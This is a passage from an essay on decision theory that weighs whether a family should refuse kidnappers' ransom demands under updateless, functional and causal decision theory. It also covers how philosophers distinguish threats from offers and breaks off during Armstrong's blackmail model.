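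The figure might describe the kidnappings that took place instead of the potential threats. Suppose that of 1,000 potential kidnappers, 20 are unresponsive and 980 are responsive. If most families in the area refuse to pay, the responsive ones might carry out only 30 kidnappings, all of families known to pay. Unresponsive kidnappers would then commit 20 of the 50 kidnappings, or 40%, although they are still only 2% of potential kidnappers. A successful refusal rule would produce a high share like this, so the high share is no reason to give up the rule.

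But the danger might really have grown. Suppose the prior gave a 5% chance to a violent period, in which 40% of potential threats come from unresponsive threateners, and a 95% chance to a normal period, in which none do. The average share is still 2%. The kind of period is reliably and publicly reported before any kidnapper acts, so the family can base its answer on the report.

| Policy | Cost in a normal period | Cost in a violent period | Average cost by the prior |
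|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Always refuse | $0 | $400,000 | $20,000 |
| Refuse, but pay in a violent period | $0 | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| Pay, but refuse in a violent period | $100,000 | $400,000 | $115,000 |

The third policy is the best, so an updateless family that learns from the report that the period is violent will pay, as its policy requires.

It would do even better if kidnappers could not see the report. They would then expect only a 5% chance of payment, well below the 27% that makes a $100,000 demand worthwhile. Responsive kidnappers would stay away even in a violent period, and the family would pay only the unresponsive ones, at an average cost of $2,000 per potential threat.

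An exception becomes expensive if kidnappers can fake the evidence for it. Suppose there is no report, and the family has to judge from signs such as fanatical messages. Let g be the chance that a responsive kidnapper can make a normal period look violent. Allowing the exception then costs, on average,

5,000 + 95,000 × g

dollars per potential threat. This is less than the $20,000 cost of always refusing only if g is below about 16%. If faking is easier than that, the updateless family refuses whatever signs it sees. In a period that really is violent, it will lose $400,000 per potential threat when it could have lost $100,000.

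The family will also keep refusing if its prior was overconfident. Suppose it was certain that the share was 2% and that any report of 40% would be an error. It would then have expected a policy of paying after such a report to be $80,000 worse than refusing, so it would have chosen to refuse. If the report turns out to be right, the family still refuses, which costs it four times as much as paying.

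### Which prior to judge from

A family whose prior is that 15% of threateners are unresponsive expects refusal to cost $150,000 per potential threat, so its best unconditional policy is to pay. It is just as updateless as the family that started from 2% and refuses. Whether UDT recommends refusal therefore depends heavily on which beliefs count as the starting point.

The family's beliefs on the day before the note arrived are a natural basis for choosing its policy, but it is hard to say why it should go back only that far. Its beliefs from ten years ago also predate the note, as do the parents' childhood beliefs. The parents knew much less as children and may have accepted a religion they have since given up, and few people would want to be bound by a policy that looked best to them at that age.

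If the family first learned from a ransom note that kidnappers operate in its area, there was never a time when it knew how they choose their victims but did not know that they had chosen one of its members. It has to imagine being in that position, which means deciding which facts to ignore. Ignoring the note but keeping the crime figures seems sensible, but UDT itself does not require this choice.

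Meacham considers using the agent's first beliefs but finds the choice arbitrary. He prefers what he calls ur-priors, the beliefs she ought to have if she had no evidence. For an agent who does not know what her initial beliefs were, he offers a version that averages over what they might have been. But even if there is one correct set of ur-priors, it is hard to see how anyone could work out what share of kidnappers would be unresponsive according to those beliefs.

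He also answers the objection that an agent should do what seems reasonable by her current beliefs. If "reasonable" means what standard decision theory recommends, the objection assumes what it is supposed to prove. Her current beliefs also still matter, because his plans specify what to do given the beliefs she has at the time, as the policy about violent periods did. This is a good answer to the charge that she ignores evidence, but it doesn't help her find the right starting point.

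Uncertainty about the prior also weakens deterrence. A family with a relative's life at stake has a strong motive to decide that its real prior was 15%, not 2%. A kidnapper who expects this reasoning will not be deterred by the family's commitment to UDT.

### What settling early gives up

Whatever prior the family chooses, it faces a trade-off between learning and strategic advantage. If its answer depends on what it learns about the kidnapper, it can adapt to him, but he can influence the answer by controlling what it learns. If the family fixes its answer in advance, he loses that influence, but the family can't correct its mistakes.

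The family can't escape the trade-off by learning everything first and deciding afterwards which information to use. The kidnapper can influence that decision if it depends on what the family has learned, and if it doesn't, learning first gains the family nothing.

Defenders of UDT reply that a good policy already handles this, because the agent uses information when that helps and disregards it when using it would invite exploitation, and so never has reason to fear learning something. The example of the violent period supports them. But the family had to use its prior to decide in advance which information would be useful and which would be dangerous, and nobody's prior covers everything. If the family had never imagined hostage-takers who want publicity, its policy would not account for them, and it might keep refusing for reasons that do not apply to such hostage-takers.

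Thinking about an opponent can hurt an agent as much as observing him. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which a human and an agent following UDT each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote, in dollars. Otherwise both receive nothing. The agent can simulate the human completely. The human can't simulate the agent, but has heard that it predicts people very well, and so writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, which is the best it can do against a 9, so being the better predictor leaves it with less money than the human.

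Choosing a policy before any observation does not help here, because the agent calculated that the human would write 9 rather than observing it. The agent could instead commit to a number before working out what the human will do, for example by always writing 5. But if both players do this, each gains by committing before it has thought about the other, and the result is a commitment race. A possible compromise is for the agent to ignore what it observes but use whatever it can work out by reasoning. Such an agent can still refuse to pay a blackmailer whose letter has arrived, but it will still write 1 against the human's 9.

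## The objection that refusing is irrational once the threat is real

A family that follows FDT or UDT refuses to pay even after the ransom note has arrived, because families that refuse seldom receive one. Many philosophers accept that such families are seldom targeted, and that it is good to be known as someone who refuses, but they deny that this settles what the family should do. They argue that once the note has arrived, the family has to choose between paying and refusing, and refusing is worse.

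### One dollar or ruin

Schwarz illustrates the objection with a simple case. Someone has committed an indiscretion that would ruin her if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. He is extremely good at predicting who will pay but not infallible, so even a firm refuser could be blackmailed. She is also certain that nothing similar will happen to her again, so refusing could not deter later blackmailers.

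Schwarz thinks that someone who is being blackmailed should of course pay. Under functional decision theory (FDT), she should refuse, because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz asks how that could matter to someone who has already been blackmailed, since she can no longer choose to avoid it.

Refusing to pay looks absurd when the demand is only $1, and it is also hard to justify under functional decision theory (FDT). If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, a follower of FDT refuses only when the blackmailer would wrongly approach fewer than one in a million of the people who would refuse him. No real blackmailer is that accurate, so in practice she would pay too.

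A more accurate blackmailer would make refusing the better policy for his targets as a group, as in the earlier case of Mechanical Blackmail. But Schwarz is asking about one woman who is already being blackmailed, and the money the others saved doesn't help her.

He admits that this is not much of an objection on its own. He thinks refusing is mad, while Yudkowsky and Soares think paying is irrational, and neither side can prove its view from premises the other accepts.

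### A bomb in plain sight

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) proposes a principle that would support this objection, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, someone who is certain of her situation and of what each act would bring her should choose the act that brings her the most. The principle needs no theory of expected value because the outcomes are certain. If a kidnapper has bound himself to kill the hostage unless the family pays, and the family knows this, the principle requires the family to pay.

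His example, Bomb, involves a predictor rather than a blackmailer. The last person left in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, which will burn her to death if she takes that box. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. The predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of her to learn which box she would take, and put the bomb in the left box only if it expected her to take the right. It left a note saying that it expected her to take the right box. It made a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases.

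Under both CDT and EDT, she pays the $100 and lives. Under FDT, she takes the left box, even though she can see the bomb in it. If her decision procedure outputs "left", so did the simulation, and the predictor almost certainly put no bomb in the box. A policy of taking the right box always costs $100, while taking the left one kills her once in a trillion trillion cases, so the left box is better unless she values her life at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

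A reader commenting on MacAskill's essay points out that the case doesn't specify what the simulated woman saw. If she saw an empty left box, she took it, and there can be a real bomb only if the predictor made a mistake. An updateless agent can then plan to take the left box when it is empty and the right one when the left contains a bomb, and so survive. The objection works only if the simulated woman also saw a bomb.

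One could also deny that anyone is ever completely certain of a fact about the world. MacAskill replies that a person is certain of whatever she counts as her evidence, and that a similar principle for near certainty would work just as well for his purpose.

Following Guaranteed Payoffs can leave a person worse off, as a simple bet shows. A good predictor offers a woman $2 if a coin lands heads and asks her for $1 if it lands tails. Nothing forces her to pay if she loses, but the predictor pays winners only if it predicts they would have paid after losing. Once the coin has landed tails, paying is a certain loss of $1, so she should refuse under Guaranteed Payoffs. The predictor foresees this and never pays her. Someone who would pay gains an average of 50 cents per bet.

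This shows that following the principle can leave people worse off. Its defenders can accept that, since they already say that a family known to pay ransoms has bad luck with kidnappers but is still right to pay. Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, doubts that it is a decisive objection to a theory that it tells people to choose a payoff they know to be lower, and he thinks this dispute is partly about words. He is more troubled by the question of which beliefs a person should use to judge her policies.

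MacAskill has another objection to FDT, which matters more for real kidnappers. Some kidnappers might guess whether a family will pay from an unrelated trait, others by following the family's own reasoning, and many by something in between. FDT treats the two extremes quite differently. He argues that at some point between them, a tiny change in how the kidnapper thinks would switch what FDT recommends from paying to refusing.

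MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about whether two people or machines are running the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever an ordinary one wouldn't, and leaves it out whenever an ordinary one would show it. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign means the same thing in both countries, but the same function in different notation if its meaning is reversed abroad. Nothing physical about the machines differs between these two cases. He expects the same problem for any account of when two procedures are merely similar.

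### Who ends up better off

Defenders of FDT want to judge decision theories by how well their followers do. In a passage that MacAskill quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that people of all views would be pleased to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, because she would get more of what she wants out of life. They think it would be odd if the correct theory were one that loving parents should keep from her.

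Schwarz answers that this depends on how one measures success. In Mechanical Blackmail, with an error rate of 0.09%, the average results are as follows.

| Average taken over | If all would pay | If all would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Targets who receive a letter | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Everyone the blackmailer considers | −$1,000 | −$900 |

Among people who face the same choice, those who pay do far better. Refusers do better only if the average includes everyone who never got a blackmail letter. Schwarz accepts that this broader average makes sense, at least where a person's own disposition prevented the letter. An engineer would use it to design an agent that does well over its whole life.

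Even then, which theory does better depends on the environment. In the table, refusing saves $100 per person, so a society that charged known followers of FDT more than that for some unrelated reason would cancel the advantage. MacAskill imagines a world that burns them at the stake, where he would hope his child followed any other theory. Yudkowsky and Soares try to exclude such cases by limiting their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in the problem at hand. They concede that they have no exact definition of fairness, and MacAskill objects that the claim is weak without one. Still, a blackmailer who avoids refusers is responding to what they would do, rather than punishing them for their theory.

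Schwarz gives a case without such a persecutor. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, his father would probably not have had him, so under FDT the son should have children and be miserable. A follower of CDT in his place stays childless and has a much better life. The son's own disposition did not cause his birth, so his existence doesn't count in FDT's favor on the engineer's measure.

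UDT uses a clearer standard, expected value judged by the agent's starting beliefs. The decision theorist Abram Demski proposed this standard in comments on MacAskill's draft. MacAskill replied with the example of someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. Judged by her earlier beliefs, he says, she should still order avocado. The reply is that she should choose a policy, and "order whichever I turn out to like" beats "always order avocado" even by her earlier beliefs. Learning about sandwiches changes her best choice because no one decided what to offer her by predicting her order.

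Demski adds that a decision problem should specify how people come to face it. Schwarz's victim faces hers because of a very rare error, which gets almost no weight under the starting beliefs. But she now knows that the error happened. Telling her that it was improbable just repeats the updateless standard, which Schwarz rejects.

### Gauthier's two theories

Philosophers had the same argument about nuclear weapons decades earlier. Gregory Kavka, in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), describes a nation that can reliably protect itself from nuclear attack only by threatening retaliation, and is confident the threat will work provided it really intends to carry it out. David Lewis notes in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984) that if the attack comes anyway, retaliating may only inflict further useless harm. A refusal rule has the same structure. Its value lies in its effect on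 other people, and when that effect fails, keeping the rule does only damage.

In 1984 David Gauthier argued that it could be rational to carry out such an intention. MacIntosh's *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* (2013) sums up the theory in two principles. An intention is rational if forming it has the best expected results, and an act is rational if it was best to intend it. By these principles, if it was rational for a family to adopt a refusal rule, it is also rational to keep it when the ransom note comes. The family would abandon the rule only if it learned that the rule could never have made a kidnapping less likely.

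Ten years later, in *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) kept this view for one kind of commitment and gave it up for another. The paper adapts David Hume's story of two farmers, one whose crops will be ready next week and one whose crops will be ready a week later. Suppose help with a harvest is worth $1,000 to the farmer who receives it and costs the helper $400. The first farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so he would gain nothing by returning the favour once his own crops are in. His neighbour can see that and won't help him, so both harvest alone and gain nothing.

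The first farmer would come out $600 ahead if he could sincerely assure his neighbour that he will return the help, but he can't do so if he thinks it will be irrational to keep his word. Gauthier finds it unsatisfactory to say that the farmer is simply doing as well as a rational person can, because being rational, unlike lacking strength, doesn't limit what someone is able to do. It is a way of choosing among the things one can do, and it would be strange if choosing well reliably left people worse off.

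An intention passes his new test if someone who carries it out still does better than if she had never formed it. The farmer's intention to keep his word passes because it earns him $600 rather than nothing, even though he could make $1,000 by breaking his word. A nation's intention to retaliate after a nuclear attack fails because retaliation leaves it worse off than if it had never made the threat. Gauthier concluded that carrying out a failed threat is irrational, and that forming the intention to do so is therefore irrational too.

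In this respect a refusal rule resembles a threat more than an assurance. If a kidnapper comes anyway and kills the hostage, the family loses $1,000,000, whereas without the rule it would have paid $100,000. Under the 1994 test, it should pay. Because the family can foresee this, it cannot sincerely resolve to refuse, so the rule deters no one unless something else binds the family to it.

Some philosophers doubt that Gauthier can separate assurances from threats. Finkelstein (1999), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, argues that the two must be accepted or rejected together, and proposes a way to bring deterrent threats under Gauthier's account of assurances. She grants that this will not persuade anyone who rejects that account. MacIntosh describes a farmer whose firm commitment to help his neighbour makes it only 80% likely that the neighbour will help first, so the farmer may end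 up having to help someone who did nothing for him. The commitment sounds like an assurance but carries the same risk as a threat, and Gauthier's later theory forbids it.

### Parfit's desert island

The British philosopher Derek Parfit denied that an act is rational just because it comes from a useful disposition. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, imagines two people on a desert island, each able to see what the other is really like. One regularly threatens to set off a bomb, hoping to enslave the other. The victim's only defence is to become someone who ignores threats, and he does. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

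Gauthier's original view implies that the victim should keep the coconut and die. Gauthier once accepted this, but later said that people need not stick to a disposition once they learn that it has failed to make their lives go better. Parfit responded by changing the story so that becoming a threat-ignorer has already saved the victim's life, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. If the victim hands over the coconut, he will be free within the hour. But the disposition has still done him more good than harm, so even the revised view implies that he should let the bomb go off.

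A family could face the same problem. Suppose its refusal rule has already prevented ten kidnappings, each of which would have cost it $100,000, but an eleventh kidnapper takes a hostage anyway. If the family refuses and the hostage dies, its total loss is $1,000,000. Eleven ransoms would have cost $1,100,000, so the rule has still left the family better off overall. But if the family pays this once, it loses only $100,000, and the first ten kidnappings will still have been prevented.

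Gauthier could say instead that an act is rational only if the disposition behind it is benefiting the agent at that moment. It could then be rational for the victim to give up the coconut and for the family to pay. But a farmer who has already received help and is moving to Florida could also rationally break his word, so the theory would no longer support keeping the promises Gauthier most wanted to defend.

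In Parfit's other, harsher example, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber watches him take it, knows what it does, and sees that threats are now pointless. Taking the drug was rational. While it lasts, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to keep them. These acts achieve nothing, since the robber already knows that threats are pointless, but they come from a state that it was good to be in. If coming from such a state made acts rational, these acts would be rational, which Parfit finds hard to believe.

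The drug case is a much weaker objection to FDT than to Gauthier's view. The robber's expectations depend on the drug and not on anything the man then decides, so a follower of FDT would have no reason to burn a manuscript. The coconut case is harder to answer, because the bomber's threats do depend on how he expects his victim to respond. A follower of FDT would hold out and die if such lapses were rare enough.

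Parfit also considers the argument that people should believe Gauthier's view because they would be better off believing it. He replies that a belief can be useful and false. In a similar example from Carlsmith, a powerful being pays millions to anyone who believes that Paris is in Ohio. The belief might be worth acquiring, but it would still be false. The same answer applies to the argument about the beloved daughter, unless one already thinks, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that a theory of choice is correct because the people who follow it do well.

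### Whether the resolve would last

MacIntosh finds a different fault, which he calls the reversion problem, in both of Gauthier's theories. Before the kidnapper acts, it is best for the family to be disposed to refuse. Once he has acted, that disposition can no longer deter him, and it is best to be disposed to pay. Under both theories, people should have the disposition that serves them best, so the family should now switch. The kidnapper can foresee this, so the family's resolve does not deter him in the first place. MacIntosh concludes that both theories recommend the same acts as the ordinary theory they were meant to replace.

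Gauthier told MacIntosh in correspondence that someone whose commitments would lapse like this does not deliberate in the most advantageous way. MacIntosh agrees, but thinks nothing in Gauthier's theories prevents the lapse as long as the person's desires stay the same. UDT prevents it because the agent never re-evaluates her policy using her later beliefs.

MacIntosh also argues that the 1994 theory contradicts itself. Suppose a hypnotist could make a family determined to refuse. Visiting him would make the family much safer, so the theory requires the visit. But the theory also forbids it, because the visit would produce an intention that is irrational under the theory. Parfit's position avoids this objection because he sees nothing irrational in arranging to have an intention that it would be irrational to carry out.

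MacIntosh thinks there is intuitive support for both of Gauthier's theories. The earlier theory favours the commitment with the best expected results, and the later one guards against the worst possible outcome. A family that never resolves to refuse avoids any risk of causing a relative's death by refusing, but it gives up a good chance of never facing a kidnapper.

### Choosing commitments instead of acts

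One response is to read FDT and UDT as theories of which commitments to make. On this reading, a person resolves, before anyone threatens her, to always do whatever she would have wanted to bind herself to do. If a blackmailer then writes to her, she can agree with Schwarz that paying would be better for her, and still refuse because of her resolution. She doesn't have to claim that refusing changes the past, or that it is rational as an isolated act.

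MacAskill is sympathetic to a version of this. He distinguishes a standard for judging acts from a procedure for making decisions. The aim in chess is to checkmate the opponent's king, but a player does better by following rules such as not bringing the queen out too early than by thinking only about checkmate. He considers CDT and EDT standards for judging acts. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly argue that FDT is a good procedure, so he finds it odd that they present the three theories as rivals.

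He proposes using CDT to evaluate everything, including acts, rules and characters. The right act for a blackmail victim may then be to pay, even if the right sort of person to be is one who refuses. These verdicts are consistent because one judges an act and the other a character. He doubts that the best procedure for a real person would look much like FDT, since nobody can do the calculations all the time. He expects it to consist mostly of rough rules of thumb.

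This leaves open what the victim should do if she has resolved to refuse but still feels able to pay. A reader asked Carlsmith a related question, which was how someone who is really bound by a commitment could violate Guaranteed Payoffs by keeping it, when she has no choice left to make. Carlsmith agreed that she could not, provided that she actually made the commitment and that it literally removes her choice. But he noted that people don't usually think of commitments that way, and see keeping a promise as something they choose to do. A family whose accounts are frozen can't be irrational in not paying, because it has no choice, but a family that has only resolved to refuse can still decide to pay.

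The commitment reading also does not help someone who never resolved to refuse. MacAskill's view implies that she should pay, while under FDT she should refuse as though she had committed herself, so the two sides disagree about what to do as well as what to call it. Even if a follower of CDT does resolve to refuse, a resolution made today still cannot affect a prediction made last week.

### Wanting to refuse

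The other solution keeps CDT and changes what people want. Donald pays Stormy because exposure would hurt him more than paying would. Schwarz imagines that Donald becomes so proud that he would rather bring her down with him than submit. Refusing is then the best act given what he wants, under both CDT and FDT, and if Stormy knows how proud he is, she does not blackmail him.

Schwarz suggests that evolution may have solved the problem this way, since situations resembling blackmail must have come up often. If he had to design an agent for the actual world, he would make it follow causal decision theory and care what happens to others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such problems practically never arise.

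In the kidnapping example, the pride must be worth more than $900,000 to the family, the same amount as the penalty that would make refusal the cheaper choice. For the woman facing ruin over $1, it must be worth more than $999,999. Pride, like the shame of funding a criminal gang, needs no court to enforce it. It also lasts after the ransom note arrives, when a resolve based on calculation may fail.

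Pride, however, is less sensitive to circumstances than FDT. A follower of FDT pays when threateners misjudge their targets too often. Someone too proud to pay refuses however often they do, and gains nothing by refusing an unresponsive threatener. If a blackmailer approaches a proud woman by mistake, she is ruined, just as a follower of FDT would be. Schwarz can call her choice rational because she now wants something different, but judged only by her money and reputation, the outcome is no better than the one he called insane. He also accepts that purely selfish people might do better over their lives with FDT.

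MacIntosh goes further and argues that rationality requires the change. If wanting something different would serve a person's present desires, she should come to want it, just as she should change her beliefs when the evidence changes. He thinks a fully rational person would change this way without drugs or hypnosis. A nation that hates all harm would come to hate all harm except retaliation against an enemy it had tried to deter. This is how he solves the reversion problem, since retaliation would be best by the nation's new desires and it would have no reason to change back.

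MacIntosh limits the new desire to opponents whom the commitment made less likely to attack. A family with this desire would refuse a kidnapper who could have been deterred but misjudged it, but would have no such reason to refuse one whom nothing could have deterred. Because the desire is more selective than pride, it gives every kidnapper a motive to pretend that nothing could have deterred him. Many people will also doubt that someone can come to want something just by seeing that wanting it would be useful. MacIntosh's proposal depends on this being possible, while Schwarz's requires only that some people are proud.

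### Whether the hostage would have agreed

Schwarz's victim risks her own ruin by refusing. In a kidnapping, the family or the government decides whether to refuse, but it is the hostage who may die, so it also matters whether the hostage could accept the rule. Finkelstein (2016), in *Reason and Morals in Hostage Negotiations*, asks whether people choosing a policy for a new society, before knowing what would happen to them, would agree to ban negotiation with hostage-takers.

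She starts with kidnappers who want only money, who nearly always release their hostages when paid and almost certainly kill them otherwise. A planner who wants the best total result would probably support the ban, because it would deter most kidnappings. Someone who might be taken hostage has to weigh the lower chance of being kidnapped against having no way to pay for release.

Suppose that without a ban, kidnappers seize 100 people in every million each year and kill two of them. If a ban deters 90% of kidnappings but the kidnappers kill everyone they still take, ten people in every million die each year. A citizen's chance of being kidnapped falls by 90%, but her chance of being killed rises fivefold. If she cares only about staying alive, she should reject any ban that deters less than 98% of kidnappings. She should accept the 90% ban, however, if she thinks captivity is more than about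 9% as bad as death.

Finkelstein suspects that many people would reject the ban once they considered how terrible it would be to have no way out. Rejecting it for that reason needs some defence, because the calculation already includes how bad death is. To justify it, a person would have to give the worst outcome more weight than its probability warrants, or hold, as some do, that a citizen has a right to her government's help whatever the effect on others.

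She also argues that a government can deter kidnappers by punishing them more severely, which would leave families free to pay ransoms. But in her example the police are weak and prosecution is unlikely, and longer sentences deter least under those conditions. If the police catch only one kidnapper in a hundred, someone who expects to make $80,000 will be deterred only if the punishment is as bad for him as losing $8,000,000.

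Finkelstein notes that the best policy for society as a whole may not be one that everybody would agree to. An official who never leaves the capital gives up nothing under the ban and may be safer if less ransom money reaches armed groups, but an aid worker in the region where those groups operate would give up the chance to be ransomed if she were kidnapped.

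## Telling a threat from an ordinary offer

A family or society that adopts a refusal rule has to decide which demands the rule covers. Suppose two strangers each ask a car owner for $1,000. One says he will burn her car unless she pays, and the other says he will repair her broken car if she does. A working car is worth $10,000 to her.

The arsonist has spent $200 on preparations, and burning the car would cost him another $100 in risk of arrest. The mechanic has spent $200 on a rare part that takes a minute to fit, and disposing of it unused would cost him another $100. The owner's losses in the table are relative to having a working car and paying nobody.

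| Course of events | Arsonist's demand | Mechanic's demand |
|---|---|---|
| She pays | Owner −$1,000, arsonist +$800 | Owner −$1,000, mechanic +$800 |
| She refuses, he does as he said | Owner −$10,000, arsonist −$300 | Owner −$10,000, mechanic −$300 |
| She refuses, he relents | Owner $0, arsonist −$200 | Owner $0, mechanic −$200 |
| He never came | Owner $0, arsonist $0 | Owner −$10,000, mechanic $0 |

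Only the last row differs. *Factors of extortion scenarios* likewise says, in general terms, that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade, because payment leaves both sides better off than the worst case.

If the owner refuses all such demands and everyone believes her, both strangers stay away. She avoids paying the arsonist $1,000, but she also loses the $9,000 she would have gained by having her broken car repaired for $1,000. Harming her means leaving her worse off than she would otherwise have been, so the rule needs a baseline for comparison. According to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, most philosophical work on coercion since Robert Nozick's 1969 essay has relied on one.

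The same words can be an offer or a threat, depending on the baseline. *Semi open thread blackmail*, an online collection of test cases, includes the case of a couple dividing the housework. If they haven't settled who does the laundry, "if you do the dishes, I'll do the laundry" is an offer. If the speaker customarily does the laundry, refusing to do it unless the other partner washes up looks more like a threat.

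### What the word "blackmail" leaves open

Decision theorists often use "blackmail" for extortion of any kind, though LessWrong's *Blackmail / Extortion* (2020) reserves it for threats to reveal information. A sceptic can object that the rule "never give in to blackmail" gives no way to recognise blackmail. The owner intuitively judges that the arsonist is a blackmailer and the mechanic isn't, and the rule only requires her to act on that judgement. Perhaps "blackmail" is just the feeling she has when her mind has concluded, by reasoning she can't inspect, that she shouldn't cooperate, rather than a feature of the situation.

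It is also puzzling why the baseline should matter. Under causal decision theory, once the arsonist has come, the outcome in which he stayed away has no bearing on the owner's choice, and the owner pays both men.

One reply is that the baseline is whatever the other person would do without making an effort. Burning a car and repairing one both take effort, so the baseline is that he does neither. This works for the two strangers, but not for a man who enjoys burning cars and would do it unprompted.

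A better reply starts with what the owner wants strangers to expect of her. A reputation for refusing to pay would deter both arsonists and mechanics, and she wants to deter only the arsonists. If she reasons updatelessly, she still gives weight to the outcome in which the arsonist stays away, even after he has shown up, and she can compare policies of paying and refusing without deciding what counts as blackmail.

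However, she still has to know what each man would do if he expected her to refuse, which is again a question about baselines. A trustee instructed never to pay, or a court enforcing a ban, also needs the forbidden payments described in terms that other people can understand and check.

### If the two had never met

The simplest baseline for telling a threat from an offer is what would have happened if the two parties had never met. A kidnapper's demand is a threat because the hostage would be at home without him, while a mechanic's price for a repair is an offer because the car would still be broken.

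Using a baseline in which the two parties had never met works well for strangers but badly for people who already deal with each other. An employer that had never met its workers would have an idle factory, so by this baseline, workers who say they will strike unless they get a raise are only offering their labour at a new price. Likewise, a country that says it will stop trading with its neighbour unless the neighbour changes a law is only offering to continue trading. The baseline also wrongly treats some offers to settle lawsuits as threats. Suppose a driver injures a cyclist, who offers to settle for $20,000 instead of suing. If they had never met, the driver would face no claim, so the cyclist's proposal counts as a threat.

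Nozick instead compared the proposal with the normal course of events. Workers normally come to work and goods normally cross the border, so by that standard the strike and the sanction count as threats. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for a university ethics course, gives Harry Frankfurt's objection that this baseline is often unstable. For example, a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but he is only making them a poorer offer.

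The normal course of events may also include extortion. If a gang has collected $1,000 a month from a shop for years, and always burns shops that don't pay, next month's demand leaves the shopkeeper no worse off than usual.

### If the target could not comply

Another approach is to ask what the other party would do if he knew that the target could not comply. In one case from *Semi open thread blackmail*, a manufacturer agrees to make a car for £100. The contract doesn't mention the colour, because black paint costs £1, green paint costs £150, and the buyer prefers black. The manufacturer then commits himself to painting the car green unless the buyer pays another £10. This demand is a threat, because green paint would cost him £149 more than black and he would never use it if he knew the buyer could not pay.

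By the same test, a kidnapper's ransom demand is a threat if he would leave a penniless family alone. Workers who say they will quit without a raise are making a threat if they would stay at their present pay when the employer had no more money, but not if they would leave for better jobs. The injured cyclist's proposal isn't a threat, because he would go to court if the driver couldn't settle. Someone who brings a meritless suit to get a settlement is making a threat, because he would drop the suit if the driver couldn't settle. A country that stops selling grain only to put pressure on its neighbour is also making a threat, but a country that would stop selling weapons to a hostile neighbour anyway is not.

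This baseline suits a refusal rule because it identifies responsive threateners, the ones whom refusal can deter. It also helps in cases where ordinary usage may mislead. Suppose a baron has a countess's embarrassing letters, and a tabloid has offered him $100,000 for them. For old times' sake, he offers to sell them to her for $50,000. A participant in the thread calls this blackmail in the ordinary sense but thinks she has no reason to commit to refusing. If she couldn't pay, the baron would sell the letters to the tabloid. If publication would cost her $200,000, buying them leaves her $150,000 better off. She should commit to refusing someone who would have to pay to get the letters published.

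But the test also counts some ordinary sales as threats. Suppose a baker gives unsold bread to people who have no money. If a customer couldn't pay, she would get the bread free, so charging her for it leaves her worse off than the baseline.

It is also unclear what it means for a target to be like a rock. The thread's author asks about an automated rock that offers £10 whenever someone says "I'll paint it green." And the target cannot easily check what the other party would have done. If she pays only people who would have carried out the harm anyway, a threatener has a reason to pretend to be one of them, or even to learn to enjoy causing harm.

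### What the target is entitled to

A third possible baseline is what the target has a right to expect. In *On the Moral Objection to Coercion*, White imagines someone who refuses to investigate a jewel theft unless the owner pays him $1,000. The owner faces the same choice whether this person is a private investigator or a police detective, but only the private investigator may make the demand, because the detective already has a duty to investigate.

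The size of the harm doesn't by itself determine whether a threat is permissible. White points out that a supervisor may threaten to fire an employee who doesn't hand in his reports, but may not threaten to slash the employee's tyres, even if the employee would much rather lose the tyres than the job.

On this baseline, a kidnapper's demand is plainly a threat. Whether a strike is a threat depends on what the law and the workers' contract allow, and for a sanction it may depend on a trade treaty. The cyclist's offer to settle is not a threat, because the driver has no right to escape a sound claim. Nor is it a threat if a woman says she will call the police unless a thief returns her car. He is worse off than if they had never met, but he was never entitled to the car.

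| Demand | Had they never met | If the target could not comply | What the target is entitled to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransom for a hostage | Threat | Threat, unless he would have kidnapped anyway | Threat |
| Strike for higher pay | Offer | Threat, if the workers would otherwise stay | Depends on the law and the contract |
| Offer to settle a sound lawsuit | Threat | Offer, if the plaintiff would go to court | Offer |
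| Trade sanction | Offer | Threat, if its only purpose is pressure | Depends on any treaty |

White wants to explain when a threat is wrong, but a refusal rule has to cover the demands that refusal would deter, and wrongful threats don't always coincide with those demands. He accepts that it can be wrong to threaten to do something even if one has the right to do it. An author is free to destroy the only copy of his own manuscript, but it would be wrong for him to threaten to destroy it to get someone to go out with him. A blackmailer, similarly, may be free to reveal a secret. A rule that covered only threats to violate the target's rights would miss both cases.

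Plea bargaining shows the same gap. White cites an American prosecutor who offered a man named Hayes five years in prison for forgery and said he would add a charge carrying a life sentence if Hayes refused. The Supreme Court allowed this because the prosecutor was entitled to bring the charge. *Blackmail, continued* describes piling up charges as blackmail of a whole group, which works only if prosecutors occasionally try someone who refuses the deal and obtain a ridiculous sentence.

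The legal philosopher Alan Wertheimer also used a moral baseline, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* says he thought several baselines were useful, depending on the question. For a refusal rule, the main question is whether refusing would make the demand not worth making.

### Two attempts at a formal definition

The researcher Stuart Armstrong began his series of posts on the problem with *The Blackmail Equation*, a model of blackmail based on his understanding of an idea of Yudkowsky's. In the model, a baron and a countess have had an affair, and he wants hush money from her, although exposure would hurt them both. The table gives their payoffs in utility.

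| | She pays | She doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| He reveals the affair | Baron −90, countess −110 | Baron −100, countess −100 |
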